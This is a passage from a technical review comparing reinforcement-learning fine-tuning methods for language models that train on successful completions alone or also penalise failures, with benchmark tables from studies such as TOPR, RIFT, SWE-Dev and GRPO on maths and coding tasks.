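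Over repeated rounds of training, models still learned faster with TOPR than from successes alone, on both GSM8K and MATH. In each round, the latest model wrote new solutions, then continued training on a batch of up to 50,000 drawn from them. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model trained this way with TOPR soon passed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on majority voting over 16 answers.

Over repeated rounds, the model increasingly trains on problems it can already solve. Anna Karenina sampling was designed to prevent this. It keeps one correct completion per problem and fills the batch with wrong ones. With 64 attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves 60 times supplies at most four wrong completions, while one it solves only four times supplies up to 60. Difficult problems therefore take up much more of the batch.

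The rule beat uniform sampling on GSM8K, 79.6% to 75.4%, but both batches contained failures, so the comparison does not test positive-only training. The rule also changes both the share of positives and the weight on hard problems, so the gain could come from either.

### RIFT and the size of its penalties

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, also compared training on successes alone with training on a model's full output. Each starting model wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 MATH problems or 4,000 NuminaMath problems. Their method, Reward Informed Fine-Tuning, maximises

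$$\sum_{y \in T^+} \log \pi(y) \;-\; 0.2 \sum_{y \in T^-} \pi(y)$$

The objective uses the usual log-probability for successes but the probability itself for failures. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the objective has an upper bound. The table gives averages over seven maths tests, with eight completions per problem.

| Starting model | Training problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@1, successes only | Pass@1, RIFT | Pass@8, successes only | Pass@8, RIFT |
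|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 | – | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 | 55.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 59.1 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
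| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 43.0 | 37.9 | 44.0 | 59.4 | 63.2 |

The paper lists the missing value as 42.4, which would give RIFT a lead of 19.1 points. But every score in that row matches the pass@1 scores of a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, so the row is almost certainly a copying error.

RIFT leads in every row, but positive-only training used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times RIFT's 2 × 10⁻⁶, and ran in different software. The last row suggests that the higher learning rate partly explains positive-only training's lower scores. In that row, training the model on its own correct answers made it worse, which a lack of penalties is unlikely to explain.

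It is also unclear how much the failures contributed. The gradient of π(y) is π(y) ∇log π(y), so each penalty has a weight of 0.2 π(y). TOPR divides π(y) by μ(y), which gives a weight near 1 at the start of training. RIFT omits this division. If π(y) is the probability of the whole completion, as in the formula, a 500-token failure with token probabilities of 0.9 has a weight of about 10⁻²⁴, and RIFT is effectively positive-only training. The penalties could matter only if the software averages the probability over tokens in some way.

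In one of the paper's experiments, raising the size of the negative reward from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8 gave average scores of 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2, differences smaller than the reported standard deviations. Liu, Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to the size of the penalty. It also fits the suspicion that the penalised examples did little, since the scores would barely change if the penalties were close to zero.

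### PCL-Reasoner and its missing comparison

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of its own solutions to difficult maths problems. The set had 14,512 right completions and 15,703 wrong ones, all from problems with a mixture of both. Training went over it about 3.4 times and maximised

$$\sum_y R(y)\, \pi(y)^{1/n}$$

where n is the number of tokens and R is +1 or −1. The nth root is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so this objective also has a ceiling, but its penalties do not vanish on long texts.

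They also hardly taper, because the root removes almost all of the change in a long completion's probability, as it does in GSPO. Training was still stable, perhaps because it was short and used a low learning rate.

The researchers left out importance weights, saying earlier work had found them ineffective. However, the ASPO paper they cite objected mainly to the weights on rewarded completions.

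During this stage of training, pass@1 rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Lu, Fan and colleagues did not train on the 14,512 successes alone, so the result shows that offline training with penalties can work on very long solutions, but not that the penalties helped.

Positive-only training might well have produced part of the gain. Average answers grew from about 22,500 to 30,600 tokens on AIME 2024, and accuracy improved most where the answers were long. The reference solutions for each training problem averaged at least 32,000 tokens, so imitating only the successful answers could also have taught the model to reason for longer.

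### Programs written by people

Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used programs that people had submitted to online programming problems. There was no record of μ, so importance weighting was impossible. The programs were put in groups of four, each with at least one correct and one incorrect program. A correct program received a reward of +1, and the penalty for an incorrect one ranged from −0.1 for failing a test to −1 for not compiling.

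The table compares supervised fine-tuning with REINFORCE using GRPO's group-relative rewards, for a 7-billion-parameter model on the APPS+ set of programming problems.

| Measure | Difficulty | Before | Supervised | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Introductory | 4.50 | 9.21 | 7.72 |
| Pass@1 | Interview | 7.01 | 11.30 | 12.14 |
| Pass@1 | Competition | 1.42 | 1.38 | 2.67 |
| Pass@10 | Introductory | 11.90 | 16.50 | 14.70 |
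| Pass@10 | Interview | 25.70 | 30.30 | 30.20 |
| Pass@10 | Competition | 8.22 | 6.29 | 11.54 |

Imitation did best on introductory problems but made the model worse on competition problems, where penalties did best. This is consistent with the argument that failures are most useful on hard problems. But the absolute scores on competition problems were very low, and the researchers did not try different learning rates.

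On APPS+ interview problems, a model of 0.5 billion parameters trained with group-relative rewards reached a pass@1 of only 0.59%, compared with 1.87% for supervised fine-tuning. Replacing each group-relative reward A with exp(A), which is always positive, raised pass@1 to 2.15%. This version still trains the model to imitate wrong programs, though more weakly than correct ones, so its higher score is not evidence that penalties help.

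### Software agents and mixed sources

In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of what TOPR would suggest. They trained models to repair software and tested them on SWE-bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people. The model trained only on successful attempts, 2,000 in total, solved 18.0% of the tasks. Models trained with two offline methods that also used failures did slightly worse, with 1,800 attempts each. The model trained with KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, solved 17.2%, and the one trained with OREO, which also learns to estimate the value of each step, solved 17.0%.

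The gaps are four or five tasks out of 500, and the positive-only run had more data. The sources of the examples are a more serious problem. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, produced all the successful attempts for KTO and OREO, while the failures came from both DeepSeek-V3 and the model in training. A method could therefore lower its loss by making the model write more like DeepSeek-V3, even if its repairs didn't improve. Wang, Hou and colleagues also suspect the mixture of sources, and suggest that the model's own failures added noise.

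In a further test, they divided 2,300 successful attempts between positive-only training and OREO. Using all of them for positive-only training gave the best result, 21.2%, which is 3.2 points above the earlier run with 2,000 attempts. That difference is larger than any between the methods, so a one-point gap is very weak evidence about the value of failures. They also tested only two ways of using failures, and neither tapers a penalty as TOPR does.

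### Rejection sampling against GRPO on nearly fresh data

Xiong and colleagues made the fairest comparison of final accuracy, tuning each method's settings separately. They trained on NuminaMath problems and used each batch for at most two updates, so the data were nearly fresh. RAFT++ is RAFT with a token ratio and PPO clipping on the successes. The table gives average accuracy over three maths tests.

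| Method | Examples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Successes | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Successes | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Both | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ trains only on successes. GRPO, which also trains on failures, scored 0.2 and 0.8 points higher, but comparisons between the plainer methods contradict each other. On the Qwen model, clipping improved the score more than adding failures did. Adding the importance ratio to RAFT without clipping made it worse, so the improvement in RAFT++ came from clipping, which stops updates on successes that have already gained enough probability.

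RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy levelled off at a low value, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved the later results of RAFT++. A short experiment can therefore favour training on successes alone even when using both kinds of example would give better results in a longer run.

Xiong and colleagues then investigated why GRPO beat REINFORCE on the Llama model. Dropping problems with only wrong completions gave the largest improvement, while dropping problems with only right ones did little. Dividing by the standard deviation barely helped. GRPO already gives zero weight to both types of problem.

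The failures that helped were on problems that the model sometimes solved, which weakens the argument that failures are most useful on the hardest problems. If all four attempts at a problem fail, a penalty moves probability to the model's other likely answers, which are probably wrong too.

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless keep problems for which every completion is wrong. Their method gives each completion a group-relative reward and adds a further −1 to every failure, so each completion in an all-wrong group receives the full penalty. Correct completions get no reward when the whole group is correct and the largest rewards when they are rare. They report that this improves both accuracy and pass@k on five maths tests. The two studies use different models and methods, so they do not show when an all-wrong group stops being harmful.

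### Negative-only training and variety

Zhu and colleagues removed the successes instead. Besides the Qwen3-4B experiment described earlier, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and drew 256 completions for each test problem. The last row of the table is for a version of REINFORCE that multiplies the rewards for successes by 0.1.

| Examples | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
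|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The methods are within 2.5 points of each other on MATH with one attempt, but the gap grows to 5.7 points with 256 attempts. With four or more attempts per MATH problem, the model trained only on successes did worse than it had before training. The AIME results point the same way but are less certain, since the last column ranges only from 13 to 17 problems out of 30.

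Reducing the rewards to a tenth puts most of the weight on failures. When 76% of completions are correct, the effective share of successes is about 24%, which is close to the range that worked best for TOPR.

Entropy fell quickly when the model trained only on successes and hardly changed when it trained only on failures. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that each rewarded update also lowers the probability of tokens that lead to other correct solutions, while a penalised update raises it.

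That explanation is incomplete. On fresh data, successes alone and failures alone give the same average update, since they differ only in the baseline. The difference in results must come from something other than the average update, such as sampling noise, the four updates that Zhu and colleagues made on each batch, or the optimiser.

Sampling noise alone can reduce variety. Suppose a model always solves a problem and uses either of two methods with probability 0.5. If the gap between their logits is the only parameter and the learning rate is 1, a positive-only update raises the probability of the sampled method to 62%, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. The average change in the gap is zero at every step, but the random steps become smaller as one method takes over, so the model tends to get stuck using that method almost exclusively. Failure-only training makes no update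 here because there are no failures, and GRPO makes none because all the rewards are equal.

### Tasks the model barely knows

Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen models on maths, which the models already did well. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison with two models on maths and on logic puzzles from SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of computer-generated puzzle. They compared standard DAPO with versions that masked out either the successes or the failures.

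| Model and test | Before | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 24.8 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

Training on failures alone taught the models nothing about the puzzles, because penalising wrong answers makes a model's other answers more likely, and almost none of those were right. Entropy stayed high, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but here the extra variety was more wrong answers.

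Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that successes are the more robust signal when a model lacks skill at a task. This is true if only one kind of example is used, but on the puzzles, training on both kinds beat training on successes alone by 17.8 points for Qwen and 8.0 for Llama. The models needed successes to begin learning, and failures became useful once the models had some successes.

The study also found signs that Qwen2.5-7B had seen some of the maths tests before. When given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 40% of them. This could make failure-only training look better than it is. But the method also improved both models on arithmetic-like puzzles that showed no sign of leakage, so prior skill seems to matter more than memorised questions.

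### Why the studies disagree

The table shows the main differences. "Both" in the last column means that a method using both kinds of example did better than one using only successes.

| Study | Who wrote the failures | Age of the data | Limit on the penalties | Skill before training | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues | The model itself | Fixed for each round | Truncated ratio | High on GSM8K, lower on MATH | Pass@1, majority vote | Both |
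| Liu, Liu and colleagues | The model itself | Fixed, three passes | Weight equal to the probability | Moderate to high | Pass@1, pass@8 | Both |
| Lu, Fan and colleagues | The model itself | Fixed, about 3.4 passes | Weight equal to the geometric mean | High | Pass@1 | Not tested |
| Wu, Anand and colleagues | People | Fixed | None | Low on APPS+ | Pass@1, pass@10 | Depends on difficulty |
| Wang, Hou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and the model | Fixed | KTO or OREO loss | Low | One attempt per task | Successes alone |
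| Xiong and colleagues | The model itself | At most 1 update | PPO clipping | Low to moderate | Pass@1 | Nearly equal |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model itself | At most 3 updates | PPO clipping in GRPO | High on MATH | Pass@1 to pass@256 | Both |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | The model itself | At most 1 update | PPO clipping | High in maths, almost none on puzzles | Mostly pass@1 | Both |

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. On nearly fresh maths data, the two methods usually differed by one or two points in pass@1, so Xiong and colleagues could reasonably call positive-only training competitive. Zhu and colleagues found a much larger difference when they allowed many attempts. The SWE-Dev experiment scored one attempt per task, so it could not have detected a loss of variety.

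Prior skill probably explains the conflicting results for training on failures alone, since Wu, Wang and colleagues changed the task but kept the method the same. It explains less well when training on both kinds of example beats training on successes alone. The largest gaps in their study were on unfamiliar puzzles, but the 0.5-billion-parameter programming model was also unskilled and gained almost nothing from penalties on APPS+. People had written the failures in that dataset, and many were presumably programs the model would never have produced. Penalising them does little to correct the model's own mistakes, and may shift probability towards outputs that were already likely.

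The effect of data age is harder to judge. The studies with fixed data report some of the widest gaps between training on successes alone and training on both kinds of example, as one would expect if imitation keeps a model close to μ, but they are also the most confounded. RIFT's lead is confounded by a difference in learning rate, and the SWE-Dev result by different sources for successes and failures. No study in the table compared the two approaches at several levels of staleness.

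There is better evidence on the effect of limiting the penalties, because Le Roux and colleagues varied how they weighted the failures in one GSM8K data set while giving successes full weight. Giving the wrong completions full weight too, as plain REINFORCE does, ruined the model. Weighting the same completions by TOPR's truncated ratio made the model substantially better than training on successes alone.
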